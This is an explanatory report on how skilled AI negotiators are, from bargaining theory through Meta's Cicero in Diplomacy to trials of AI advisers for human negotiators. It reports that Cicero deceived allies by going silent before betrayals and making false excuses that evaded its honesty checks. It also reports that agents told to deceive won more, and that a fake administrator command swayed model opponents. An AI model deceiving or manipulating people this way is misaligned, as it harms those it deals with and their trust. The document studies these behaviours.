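# How well AI agents negotiate against people, and what a private AI negotiator could gain in high-stakes deals

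## Where bargaining leverage comes from and what skill adds

Bargaining is how two parties who would both gain from a deal settle its terms when each wants different ones. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now bargain by making offers, arguing for them and responding to the other side's. If the leaders of one AI company had a better negotiator of this kind than anyone else could get, they could use it in talks with investors, partners or governments. Its value to them would depend on how much skill affects the terms of a deal, which economists were studying long before machines could bargain.

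### The bargaining range and a house sale

A party's outside option is what it gets if there is no deal. Negotiation teachers call the best one the BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). The outside option determines the party's reservation price, the worst price at which it still prefers a deal. For a seller, this is the lowest price it will take, and for a buyer, the highest it will pay. When the buyer's reservation price is above the seller's, every price between the two leaves both sides better off than walking away. These prices make up the bargaining range, which textbooks call the ZOPA (zone of possible agreement). When the buyer's reservation price is below the seller's, no such price exists and the sensible outcome is no deal.

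The surplus is the total gain from a deal over both sides' outside options, and a side's surplus share is the fraction of it that this side obtains. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, give the arithmetic for a sale in which only the price is open. If s is the seller's reservation price and b the buyer's, the surplus is b − s, and at a price p the seller's share of it is (p − s)/(b − s). Call that share a, rearrange, and the price comes out as

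price = s + a(b − s)

Negotiators claim value by pushing the terms in their own favour, and create value by enlarging the surplus, usually by trading across issues. They can't create value when price is the only issue, since each dollar the seller gains is a dollar the buyer loses.

Suppose a house seller will accept $400,000 and the buyer will pay up to $500,000, so the surplus is $100,000. An even split gives a price of $450,000. A seller who bargains better and wins 60% of the surplus gets $460,000. If instead she bargains no better than the buyer but has a rival bid of $480,000, her reservation price rises to $480,000, the surplus shrinks to $20,000, and an even split gives $490,000. The rival bid adds $40,000 to her price, while the extra skill adds $10,000. To reach $490,000 by skill alone, she would have to win 90% of the original surplus.

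The rival bid also reduces how much skill can add. With only $20,000 to divide, a seller who wins 60% instead of half gains $2,000. Even if the buyer hired the best negotiator and held her to her reservation price, the buyer would still pay $480,000.

Economists disagree about whether this arithmetic should start the split from the rival bid. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, argued that an outside option should affect the final deal only if the bargainer would otherwise take it. A seller who expects $450,000 and holds a bid of $480,000 would take the bid, so the buyer has to match it but has no reason to exceed it, and the price is $480,000. A bid of $430,000 would not change the price, whereas the formula above would raise it to $465,000. Their experiment favoured this prediction over the conventional one. Even on their account, the rival bid is worth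 three times as much to the seller as the extra skill.

A party's fallback affects the split if talks may collapse on their own at any moment, but only puts a floor under its terms if the party would have to choose to leave. Muthoo (2000) illustrates the first case in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. A seller values her house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000. If they are equally patient, they would probably settle at £60,000. But each day there is a small chance that the housing market picks up and ends the talks, after which she would sell to someone else at a profit of £3,000 and he would buy another house at a gain of £7,000. They are then dividing only the remaining £10,000, at a price between £53,000 and £63,000, and an even split gives a price of £58,000.

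### Where the split comes from

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) gave the classic argument for an even split. He assumed two highly rational people who fully know each other's preferences, and set the value of no deal at zero for both. He argued that a reasonable outcome should meet three conditions: no other deal is better for both people, removing deals they would not have chosen doesn't change their choice, and the outcome is symmetrical if their positions are. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. For the house, the product (p − 400,000)(500,000 − p) is largest at $450,000. If the seller's starting point is the rival bid instead, the product is largest at $490,000. When both sides can pay in money, the rule gives each the same profit.

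In the economist Rasmusen's simpler explanation of the even split, whoever has the larger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

In Nash's solution, the outside options determine the price and skill has no effect, because Nash assumed the two people were "equal in bargaining skill". The symmetry condition expresses that assumption mathematically.

Nash did not describe any actual haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, did, with two players who take turns to propose a division of a surplus of size 1. Delay costs them: a gain that comes one round later is worth only a fraction d1 of its value to player 1 and a fraction d2 to player 2. Say that player 1 keeps x whenever she proposes, and player 2 keeps y whenever he does. Player 2 will accept an offer only if it gives him at least as much as waiting a round and making his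 own, so 1 − x = d2 × y. The same reasoning applied to player 1 gives 1 − y = d1 × x. Solving the pair,

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1 × d2)

If both sides lose 10% of the value with each round, the first to propose gets 52.6%, and a seller who makes the first offer on the house gets about $452,600. If she loses only 5% a round while the buyer still loses 10%, her share rises to 69% and the price to about $469,000. If she loses 10% and the buyer 5%, she gets about $434,500. When each round costs a fixed sum instead, a first proposer with the lower cost takes the whole surplus, and one with the higher cost gets only an amount equal to the other side's cost. The model involves no persuasion. Each player works out what the other would get by waiting, and the second accepts the first offer.

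Patience is therefore a form of leverage, and a party can prepare it in advance. Muthoo's examples are a union that builds up a strike fund the year before wage talks, and the British Coal Board, which stockpiled a year's worth of coal under Margaret Thatcher before her government confronted the miners. Tolerance for risk also helps, since the side that fears a breakdown less can hold out longer. So does a commitment that would be damaging to break. If a government has promised its voters to concede nothing on tariffs, backing down would hurt it politically, which gives the other side a reason to give way. But if both governments have made such promises and the promises conflict, they may reach a deal late or not at all.

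### What skill can do

Nash's bargaining model assumes that both sides are equally skilled and have full knowledge. When those assumptions don't hold, a good negotiator can win a larger share, infer the other side's reservation price, change the other side's beliefs about the negotiator's own reservation price, and find trades across issues.

When only price is at stake, winning a larger share of the surplus and closing more deals tend to go together. Bergemann and colleagues ran a tournament among five language models from 2025, with 15,000 negotiations over the same 600 product listings. Each model had a reservation price that its opponent could not see. The most successful model opened far above its cost as a seller and then came down in measured steps, and it had both the largest surplus share and the highest rate of closed deals. Bergemann and colleagues interpret the series of offers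 as a way to find out what a particular buyer will pay. A cautious model that conceded quickly did worst as a buyer on both measures, because quick concessions show the seller how much room is left. Every model had the same instructions, including advice to open aggressively and pace concessions, so the gap between them reflects how well each followed that advice. With five models, the link between style and result is only a correlation.

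A negotiator who knows the other side's limit still needs a way to make them concede. A seller who learns that the buyer would pay $500,000 can ask for $499,000, but the buyer can keep offering $401,000. In the models above, the buyer gives in because he is impatient, fears the talks will break down or believes the seller's commitment.

His beliefs matter because he never sees the seller's outside option, only what she tells him about it. If he is convinced that she holds a bid of $480,000, he will bargain as though she did, so a successful bluff is worth as much as a real bid. But a bluff is less reliable, because he may ask for proof or give the claim less weight depending on who or what he thinks is behind it. If he walks away, a seller with a real bid sells for $480,000, while a bluffer is back at $400,000. Muthoo notes that costly delays such as strikes make private information credible,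 since a party in a weak position cannot sustain them for long.

Trading across issues is the one use of skill that need not come at the other side's expense. Nash's own example is a barter between Bill, who has a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack, who has a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The pen is worth 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, the knife 6 and 2, and the toy 4 and 1. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack everything but the box in return for the pen, the toy and the knife, which leaves Bill better off by 12 and Jack by 5. If they can also use money, they need to exchange only the goods that the other person values more, so Bill gives the book and Jack gives the pen, the toy and the knife. The total gain rises from 17 to 18, and if Bill pays Jack 9, each of them gains 9.

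People often miss gains of this sort. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of business school students a job offer to negotiate, with several terms open and each side's priorities private. Across 23 pairs, the deals reached 87.4% of the largest possible surplus. Pairs of GPT-5 agents, using a model OpenAI released in August 2025, reached 96%. A better negotiator in this sense increases the total that both sides can divide, but does not necessarily get a larger share of it.

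### Deals that private information destroys

Negotiating skill cannot guarantee that two sides reach every deal that would benefit both. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved this for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for an object. The two values are independent, their possible ranges overlap, and either party can refuse to take part. Under those conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale every time the buyer values the object more than the seller does, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. This is because the seller has a reason to overstate their value and the buyer has a reason to understate theirs.

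In the house example, suppose the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $400,000 and $500,000. Both name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average. Chatterjee and Samuelson, whose work Myerson and Satterthwaite draw on, worked out how rational players behave under these rules. A seller whose true value is $430,000 names $445,000, and a buyer whose true value is $450,000 names about $441,700. The house stays unsold, although any price between $430,000 and $450,000 would have suited them both.

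Under this procedure a sale happens only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter of the range, here $25,000. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure produces larger total gains. Of the sales where the buyer values the item more than the seller does, 56% go through. These account for 84% of the possible gain, because the lost sales are those with the smallest gains. The theorem depends on values being spread over the whole range. If each side could have only one of two values, a fixed price might capture all the possible gain.

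This limit applies even to two highly skilled negotiators if neither can tell what the deal is worth to the other. A negotiator who could reliably infer the other side's value would escape the limit, because that value would no longer be private. This is probably the biggest difference exceptional skill could make.

### How much skill is worth in a real market

The best evidence that factors other than leverage matter substantially comes from hospitals. Grennan (2014), in *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage*, studied what 96 American hospitals paid for coronary stents, the small metal tubes that hold open a blocked artery, from January 2004 to June 2007. Hospitals paid different prices for the identical stent from the same manufacturer. Grennan (2011), in *Price Discrimination and Bargaining*, put the gap between hospitals at the 25th and 75th percentiles of price at $310 for a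 single model, or about $300,000 a year for each hospital.

To explain the gap, Grennan estimated each hospital's willingness to pay for each stent, the manufacturers' costs and the effect of competition. These gave him a bargaining range for every pairing of hospital and manufacturer. He then raised each side's gain in Nash's product to its own exponent, which allows uneven splits because a side with a larger exponent gets a larger share. He calls these exponents bargaining ability, and differences in them accounted for 79% of the variation in price.

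The 79% includes more than negotiating skill, because Grennan defines bargaining ability as whatever places the price within the range. A hospital that can easily wait for a deal would count as having high bargaining ability, so the figure combines the patience in Rubinstein's model with a purchasing manager's talent. It also describes differences between hospitals that chose from the same few suppliers, since four manufacturers made more than 99% of American stent sales. When everyone has similar alternatives, ability explains more of the remaining differences. For example, two house sellers who both hold a $480,000 bid can differ only in how they split the last $20,000 with the buyer.

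Evidence from other markets points the same way. According to Bergemann and colleagues, a study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations by Backus and colleagues found that patient buyers paid less and experienced traders captured more of the surplus. Experience seems to matter among hospitals too. Grennan found that much of a firm's bargaining ability was specific to that firm, and that these abilities changed over the study's three and a half years in a way that suggests learning.

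## Cicero against human players of Diplomacy

In 2022, Meta tested an AI negotiator against people in the board game Diplomacy. The game has no money, and players don't have to keep their promises, whereas a hospital and a stent maker bargain over money and sign a binding contract.

In Diplomacy, seven players each run a European power in the years before the First World War. A player who takes 18 of the map's 34 supply centres wins outright, but usually nobody does, and the players share out the score according to the centres they hold at the end. Each turn begins with private one-to-one talks, in which players can say whatever they like. Then all seven submit their orders at the same moment, telling each army or fleet to stay put, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, which may belong to someone else. If two units with equal support try to enter the same region, neither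 gets in, so a player can rarely advance without help from another player's pieces. Players trade this support with each other. A player who can't reach a deal can fight on alone or find a different ally, and an agreement holds only if both sides still want to keep it when they submit their orders.

### How Cicero worked

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, December 2022) describes Cicero, which combined a planning program with a small language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The language model's training data included almost 13 million messages from 40,408 games that people had played on the website webDiplomacy.

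The human games also mattered for the planner. A program that learns only by playing against copies of itself can become unbeatable at a two-player game such as chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But Diplomacy also requires allies, and a program trained this way learns conventions that people don't share. Meta had already built such a program, which was superhuman at a two-player version of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people.

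On each turn Cicero started by predicting what the other players would do. A model trained on the human games estimated how likely a person was to make each move, given the board and the conversation so far. Imitation alone is brittle, because the model can pick up accidental links between what people say and what they do. So the planner assumed that each player wanted two things, to do well and to play roughly as people usually play. It gave each player the payoff

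U = u − λ × D

where u is the player's expected score, D measures how far the player's behaviour departs from the human pattern, and λ sets the price of departing from it. The planner then worked towards predictions in which the probability of a move is proportional to

(its probability in the human pattern) × exp(Q/λ)

where Q is the score the player can expect from that move. To take invented numbers, suppose that people who have just agreed a truce keep it 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and that attacking would bring an extra hundredth of the total score. With λ at 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack barely rises, to 22%. With λ at 0.01 it rises to 40%. Cicero used a spread of values for λ, since some players calculate more coldly than others. This is also how it dealt with liars. It had no lie detector running during play, but it gave a promise less weight when the other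 player stood to gain by breaking it.

Cicero then picked the move with the best expected score against those predictions, slightly favouring moves that fitted what it had been saying. Before writing to another player, it settled on an "intent", meaning the orders it actually planned to give and the orders it hoped the other player would give. For the other player's orders, it chose the plausible move that was best for Cicero.

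The language model could write messages to fit the intent because Meta's researchers had used another model to label each message in the human games with the orders it seemed to point to. They trained the labelling model without the 5% of turns in which a player had most likely been lying, so that the labels would reflect what a message said and not a later betrayal. Two expert players, both members of the project, rated messages for 126 game situations and judged 93% of Cicero's consistent with its plan, against 76% for a version that saw only the conversation.

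Cicero then filtered its drafts. Sixteen classifiers checked for nonsense and rejected 53% of drafts in the league games. Another filter removed about 19% for making Cicero's planned orders look less likely. When the choice of message could noticeably change Cicero's expected score, it compared eight drafts and dropped the worst three. It also redid its whole plan every time it sent or received a message, and played the latest plan at the end of the turn.

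Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. Cicero asks, "Do you want to call this fight off?" and offers to turn on Italy, leaving England free to deal with Russia. If England agrees to leave the English Channel in return for Cicero's fleet going back to the North Atlantic, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, so it withdraws the fleet as agreed and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England instead answers that it can't trust Cicero, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an English attack, so its fleet attacks Edinburgh and its armies stay to guard the coast.

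In a third reply, England sets a trap by accepting on condition that Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. The planner calculates that this would leave Cicero too exposed, so it withdraws the fleet and keeps the armies where they are, without the language model having to recognize the trap. Cicero bases any further message on that plan, and a filter that compares messages with planned orders is meant to block any draft that promises to leave Kiel.

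### The league games

Meta entered Cicero in an online league on webDiplomacy between 19 August and 13 October 2022. It played 40 games against 82 people and sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also came first in an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants.

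Cicero's average score of 25.8% was 1.8 times an even seventh of the points (14.3%), a strong result over 40 games. Calling it "more than double" the other players' average makes the margin sound larger than it was. The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so Cicero's higher score lowers the average of the other six, in this case to 12.4%.

The format probably helped Cicero. Players had five minutes per turn to negotiate with up to six others, which is easier for a program than for a person typing. Bakhtin and colleagues suggested that the time pressure also hid Cicero's mistakes, because hurried people also contradict their own plans or misread the board, as Cicero sometimes did.

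### What the players noticed

Players in the league did not know which games included Cicero. The website tells its users that it takes part in AI research, but Meta revealed Cicero only after the experiment had finished. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain in their supplement that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass for a person, and expected players to treat it differently if they knew. In an earlier trial without messages, several players had tried to work out which opponent was the AI so they could attack it. During the 40 league games, no player's messages suggested that they thought they were facing an AI, though one player said after a game that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot.

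In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found that people could tell Cicero from human players. They told players that there would be a machine at the table and asked them to guess which opponents were machines. They scored the guesses from 0 to 1 on a measure that combines how many machines a player found with how many accusations were right. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn of moves to 0.81 by the end, and players who had met Cicero before did better than newcomers. They concluded that Cicero can't pass as human once people know such systems exist.

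I would put less weight on the 0.81 than they do.

Copies of Cicero filled 99 of the 168 seats in these games, so if the measure reflects how well players identified machines, a player who accused every opponent of being one would also have scored about 0.8. In a survey of the players, 29% of answers agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs" and 33% disagreed.

The two results are compatible. The 2022 players were busy and had no reason to look for a machine, so their silence is weak evidence that Cicero's messages seemed human. The 2024 players had twice as long for each turn and were told to guess.

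### The 2024 re-examination

Wongkamjan and colleagues wanted to measure Cicero's skill at talking separately from its skill at moving pieces. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums, paid them at least $70 a game, and ran 24 games, totaling over 200 hours of human play. Each game had two to four people, with Cicero playing the other seats.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 if it had played only as well as the people. The gap is clearer in the final positions. Copies of Cicero playing Austria finished with 7.9 supply centres on average, against 1.0 for people playing Austria. With Turkey the averages were 6.9 and 1.1, and with Italy they were almost level at 4.1 and 3.9.

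Wongkamjan and colleagues ran another 180 games with Cicero in every seat to find out how much the messages contributed. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three sent either full natural language, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Messages about moves did best, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8 more centres.

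This is good evidence that copies of Cicero gain little by talking to one another, but much weaker evidence about games with people, who might respond to a friendly message in ways that another copy would not. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned to test a restricted Cicero against people, which would be a more direct experiment.

Before each round of talks in the games with people, players entered the orders they planned to give. A persuasion attempt counted as successful if one player suggested a move that another had not planned, and the other then made it. Cicero and the human players each made such suggestions in roughly 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. Distrust may explain part of the gap, because the players knew a machine was present and may have ignored good suggestions from an opponent they thought was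 the machine.

People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. The players marked their own messages as truthful or not, and they marked 273 messages to Cicero and 45 to other people as lies. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent, a sixfold difference. But people sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other. About 5.3% of the messages to Cicero were lies, compared with about 2.0% of those to other people, which is still a large gap. Wongkamjan and colleagues think people lied more freely because they believed Cicero would not hold a grudge. They did not compare lying before and after a player recognised Cicero as a machine, so the link between recognition and lying is plausible but unmeasured.

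### Whether Cicero deceived people

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they controlled Cicero's messages so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design supports a narrow version of this claim, since each message started from the orders Cicero intended to give at that moment.

But Cicero updated its plan after every message. It could promise England a truce in the first minute, agree to a better deal with Germany in the third, and attack England when the turn ended, without sending a message that was false when written. Wongkamjan and colleagues count that as deception, because it leaves England acting on a false belief. Much of the disagreement is about whether honesty requires telling an ally that the plan has changed.

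Cicero usually stopped writing to a player it was about to betray, according to Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on it. His account appears in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour. Cicero's honest drafts would have revealed the attack, so the filter for strategically bad messages rejected them all. After a move that had annoyed an ally it was still working with, Cicero would often open the next turn by apologising and claiming that it had not seen the ally's message in time. Zijlstra presumed that it had learned this from people, who often write such things after a silence. Players frequently accepted the excuse and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't use it on them twice.

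That excuse was false, and it worked. Cicero's honesty controls would not have caught it, because they compared messages with planned orders, and a claim about having missed a message isn't about either side's orders. So "largely honest" fairly describes what Cicero wrote about its next move but is too generous for how it treated its allies.

Wongkamjan and colleagues also counted broken commitments, in which a player agreed to a specific move and then did something else. Their software found them in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other, so by this measure Cicero was more reliable than the people it played. However, when they checked a sample by hand, only 51% of the flagged cases were real, and the software had missed 29% of the real ones. It also could not detect a false promise of alliance that named no move,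 or Cicero's usual method of going silent before an attack.

The players, however, thought Cicero lied more than people did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, about twice the 7.1% for messages from other people. But they were poor at detecting lies, correctly spotting only five among the messages that people sent each other. A negotiator can therefore keep its word more often than the people around it and still have a worse reputation.

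### Language models at Diplomacy since Cicero

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner and a large archive of human games. By 2025, general-purpose language models could play the full game without either. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) wrote software that describes the board in text and lets any model negotiate and give orders. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders broke the rules, a sign that they were far from expert play.

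Duffy and colleagues ran o3 and Kimi-K2 again without messages, and o3 was clearly ahead, by 3.1 points on their scoring scale. With messages, its lead was only 0.65 points and could have been chance. One explanation they considered is that o3 had built such good relations with the other players that it became reluctant to take their territory. They also tested how well models playing Turkey could win over powers that regarded Turkey as an enemy. Lies and apologies worked much better than appeals to reason or fairness. A fake administrator's command worked about as often as the best of these and shifted the targets' attitudes more than twice as far. All the targets were copies of another small model, and a person would presumably not obey such a command.

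In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a large open model, Qwen3-235B, on the game itself by trial and error, for about $30,000. They rewarded it mainly for gaining supply centres. Of the two training runs they analysed, one improved the model's play and the other did not. Neither of these projects tested its models against people, so Cicero's games remain the stronger evidence about human opponents, even though Cicero's language model is long out of date.

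### Planning and negotiating

A win at Diplomacy mainly shows that a player can work out which moves are good. Cicero beat human players even though it persuaded them only about half as often as they persuaded each other. Its talks were still relevant, because knowing what each deal is worth to each side is part of negotiating. That knowledge let Cicero accept England's truce and refuse to leave Kiel. In terms of the house sale, Cicero was good at estimating reservation prices but less good at changing them.

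Other evidence suggests that talk also matters in games between people. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, labelled the tactics in messages from human games and compared them with each player's gains. Every tactic they looked for correlated with gaining supply centres. Discussing concrete moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by building rapport, at 0.20. Winners used these tactics more than losers with the same number of centres. The correlations are modest, and they may partly reflect planning, since a player with good plans has more to talk about.

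*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of negotiation more clearly because it uses a game designed to depend less on calculation than Diplomacy does. The four-player game is based on Risk, with a small map, secret objectives and private, non-binding talks. When the researchers barred one of their AI agents from negotiating, its win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3%. Telling agents to bargain more aggressively raised the win rate to 30.9%, and telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7%. Negotiating therefore changed who won, which it had barely done in the games between copies of Cicero.

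The AI agents had no clear advantage over people in these games. In 82 games, each with one person against three agents, the person won 41.5% of the time, compared with an even share of 25%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, won 44.6% from the same starting positions against other AI agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people were students and staff at one university, not expert players. They promised their opponents military help in about one in 16 deals, while the agents did so in more than one in three. People were also more inclined to make a counteroffer, but the agents tended to accept the deal they were offered.

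## People who negotiate with an AI adviser at their side

Cicero was better than people at planning but worse at persuading. This suggests dividing the work so that the program works out what to aim for and a person does the talking. People also seem to prefer that arrangement. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people tried three kinds of AI help in a bargaining game. For any future game, 44% wanted an AI adviser and only 19% wanted an AI agent that would act for them.

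### Cicero as an adviser

Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, turned Cicero into an adviser called Pholus. They ran 12 games of Diplomacy with 41 players. Some were veterans from Diplomacy websites and tournaments, and others were board game enthusiasts from university clubs who did not know the rules. Each game had two to five people, and Cicero played the other seats. Pholus followed the player's board and messages, worked out what Cicero would do in that seat, and offered that as advice, updating it whenever the player sent a message. On every turn, each player was randomly assigned to see suggested moves, suggested messages, both or neither.

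Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while veterans accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. These rates understate how much the advice influenced people, because players often rewrote a suggested message in their own words. Veterans also said the suggested moves often matched what they already had in mind.

Gu and colleagues used a regression to separate the effects of suggested moves and suggested messages. It predicted how many supply centres a player would gain or lose in a turn from their country, the stage of the game, their experience and the advice they saw. Players did best when they saw both kinds of advice, and slightly better than average when they saw only moves. Seeing no advice lowered the prediction by about 0.05 centres a turn. With about 26 turns per player, that is little more than one centre over a game.

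Players who saw only messages did worse than average, possibly because a message is useful only to someone who shares the plan behind it. Gu and colleagues suspect that the advice fitted Cicero's aims better than the player's, since it could recommend hostile moves against a power that the player wanted as an ally. In one game, the player controlling Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested feigning ignorance. The player ignored this, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and kept the city.

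Gu and colleagues conclude that advised novices played as well as veterans. In five games where novices saw both kinds of advice, only one player was knocked out, whereas a single game usually knocks out three or four. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centres than they started with. That is impressive for people who had just learned the rules, but five games is a small sample. The regression also appears to assume that advice helps everyone equally, so it can't show whether novices gained more from it than veterans.

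Even with advice, people did not reach Cicero's level. Cicero won eight of the 12 games, down from 20 of 24 in the same format when Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play without advice. The advice may have helped, but the drop could easily be chance, and people held more of the seats in some of the later games.

### Advice in a trading game

The chip game that Zhu and colleagues used is closer to ordinary bargaining. Three players hold coloured chips that are worth different amounts to each player, and nobody knows the others' values. On each of nine turns, one player proposes a swap and the other two accept or decline. Groups without AI reached 53.7% of the largest possible surplus in an earlier experiment with the same rules, and groups of AI agents reached 59.5% in simulations.

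The 243 people formed 81 groups, and each group played three games, with a different kind of help in each. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash provided all three kinds of help. The adviser suggested an action, which the player could change. The coach commented on the player's own draft. The agent acted for the player, who could not veto its actions. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, and could not see whether the others were using it.

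| Kind of help | Share of offers made with AI | Change in group surplus, as a share of the maximum | Players who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 54.9% | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | 43.4% | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Agent | 48.5% | +8.4 points | 19% |

The gains from the adviser and the coach were too small to distinguish from zero. The agent's gain was significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). That gain would also put these groups at about 62%, above the groups made up entirely of AI agents, even though people made half of their offers themselves. Part of it therefore probably comes from chance, or from a difference between these players and those in the earlier experiment.

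Zhu and colleagues blame the adviser's poor results on a "human filter". Players often didn't ask for a suggestion, and they changed 29% of the offers it suggested, more often making the trade smaller than larger. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of players changed an offer after its feedback, and players kept their original decision to accept or decline 96% of the time.

This explanation is only partly convincing. Accepted offers made with the adviser's help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, close to the agent's 3.29, and were about as numerous. The difference was larger for offers people made without help, which averaged 2.68 in the adviser games and 3.11 in the agent games. Zhu and colleagues think the agent's offers improved the trading for everyone, but they acknowledge that better bargainers may have chosen to negotiate without help.

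The setting also gave players little time to use the advice. They had 60 seconds to make an offer, and the model took about ten of those seconds to respond. Someone preparing for a merger has far more time to read and question advice.

Everyone in a group had the same help, so the trial can't show how much an adviser benefits a negotiator when the other side has none. It mainly measured whether the AI created value. In the agent games, players who made all their own offers did slightly better than those who used the agent, so there was no sign that it claimed value at others' expense.

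### Advice for one side only

*When AI Joins the Table* comes closer to the case of a private AI negotiator. In the study, 120 senior executives negotiated simulated business deals, some with a language model and some without. Those with a model had two and a half hours of training in using it to negotiate and an hour to prepare. During the 35 minutes of talks, they could consult it in one three-minute break.

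When only one side had a model, buyers with the model did 48.2% better than their counterparts, and sellers with it did 40.6% better. *Why AI Gives Negotiators 48% Better Outcomes*, an episode of the podcast AI meets Negotiation Expertise by the same researchers, describes these figures as the extra value gained compared with the other side. If so, advised buyers took about 60% of the surplus and advised sellers about 58%. In the house sale, a buyer with 60% would pay $440,000 instead of $450,000.

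When both sides had models, their joint gains were 84.4% higher than in talks without AI. The gap between the two sides was only 2.2%, so a side with a model lost most of its advantage once the other side had one too.

These are the largest effects in any of the trials, but they come from one experiment and need more support. If the executives were split evenly among the four conditions, there were only about 15 pairs in each. Some of the gain may also have come from the training or the hour of structured preparation rather than the model's advice. Joint gains could rise this much only if executives without AI had missed at least 46% of the available surplus. The business students in *PieArena* missed about 13%, so a rise that large would have been impossible in their task.

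Coaching between negotiations has also helped buyers get lower prices. *ACE* (2024) tested a system that acts as a practice partner and points out mistakes, according to *PON AI Summit*, a set of talk summaries from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. Buyers who received its feedback after one negotiation paid an average of $12,485 in the next, compared with $13,091 for buyers without feedback. However, the coached buyers had already paid $233 less in the first negotiation. Allowing for that, feedback saved buyers about $370, or 3% of the price.

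The evidence for live advice in ordinary conversations is thinner. In *A Dynamic Strategy Coach for Effective Negotiation* (2019), sellers received suggestions while they bargained with human buyers. Those who followed the suggestions made substantially higher profits, but they may have been better negotiators anyway. Harang Ju of MIT has designed a more direct test, which randomly assigns pairs of negotiators to receive either no AI help or live suggestions, in a warmer or more dominant style, for their chat messages. His summary for Harvard PON gives no results.

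An AI coach may not be the best way to help people feel ready to negotiate. In *Does AI Coaching Prepare us for Workplace Negotiations?*, Duddu, Min and colleagues (2025) gave 267 people either a purpose-built AI coach, ChatGPT or a plain handbook. The handbook scored higher than both AI tools on usability and on how empowered people felt, although the purpose-built coach reduced fear the most. In interviews, people said the AI's guidance came in fragments, while they could read and review the handbook as a whole. The study did not measure the terms people went on to negotiate.

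### How much of the edge survives

A person who negotiates with an AI's advice can get almost all the benefit of its skill at judging deals. A Diplomacy player who copies a good move benefits from it fully, and an executive can learn before a meeting which concessions matter little to their own side but a lot to the other. Skill in live conversation is harder to pass on, because a person can't consult a model before every sentence. Cicero lost little for this reason, but a model that was better than people at persuasion would lose more.

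Senior negotiators could also benefit less from an adviser. Company leaders are probably more like the Diplomacy veterans, who accepted about one suggested move in 16, than the novices, who accepted one in three. Ignoring advice does the most harm when it includes something the expert missed. On this evidence, an adviser is most useful to a negotiator who has time to prepare, is willing to change plans and faces someone without similar help.

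### Flagging offers that are too good to be true

An adviser can also check the other side's offers. People may need encouragement to use one this way, since players in the chip game used AI for about half of their offers but only about a quarter of their replies.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, built such a checker for Diplomacy. It picks out messages in which one player asks another to make a particular move, and converts the proposal into a set of orders. Cicero's planner then estimates how each player would fare if the recipient goes along with the proposal or sticks to their own plan, and if the sender keeps the promise or breaks it. Write R for the recipient's expected score and S for the sender's. The checker calculates three numbers:

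bait = R(go along, promise kept) − R(own plan, promise kept)

switch = R(go along, promise kept) − R(go along, promise broken)

edge = S(go along, promise broken) − S(own plan, promise broken)

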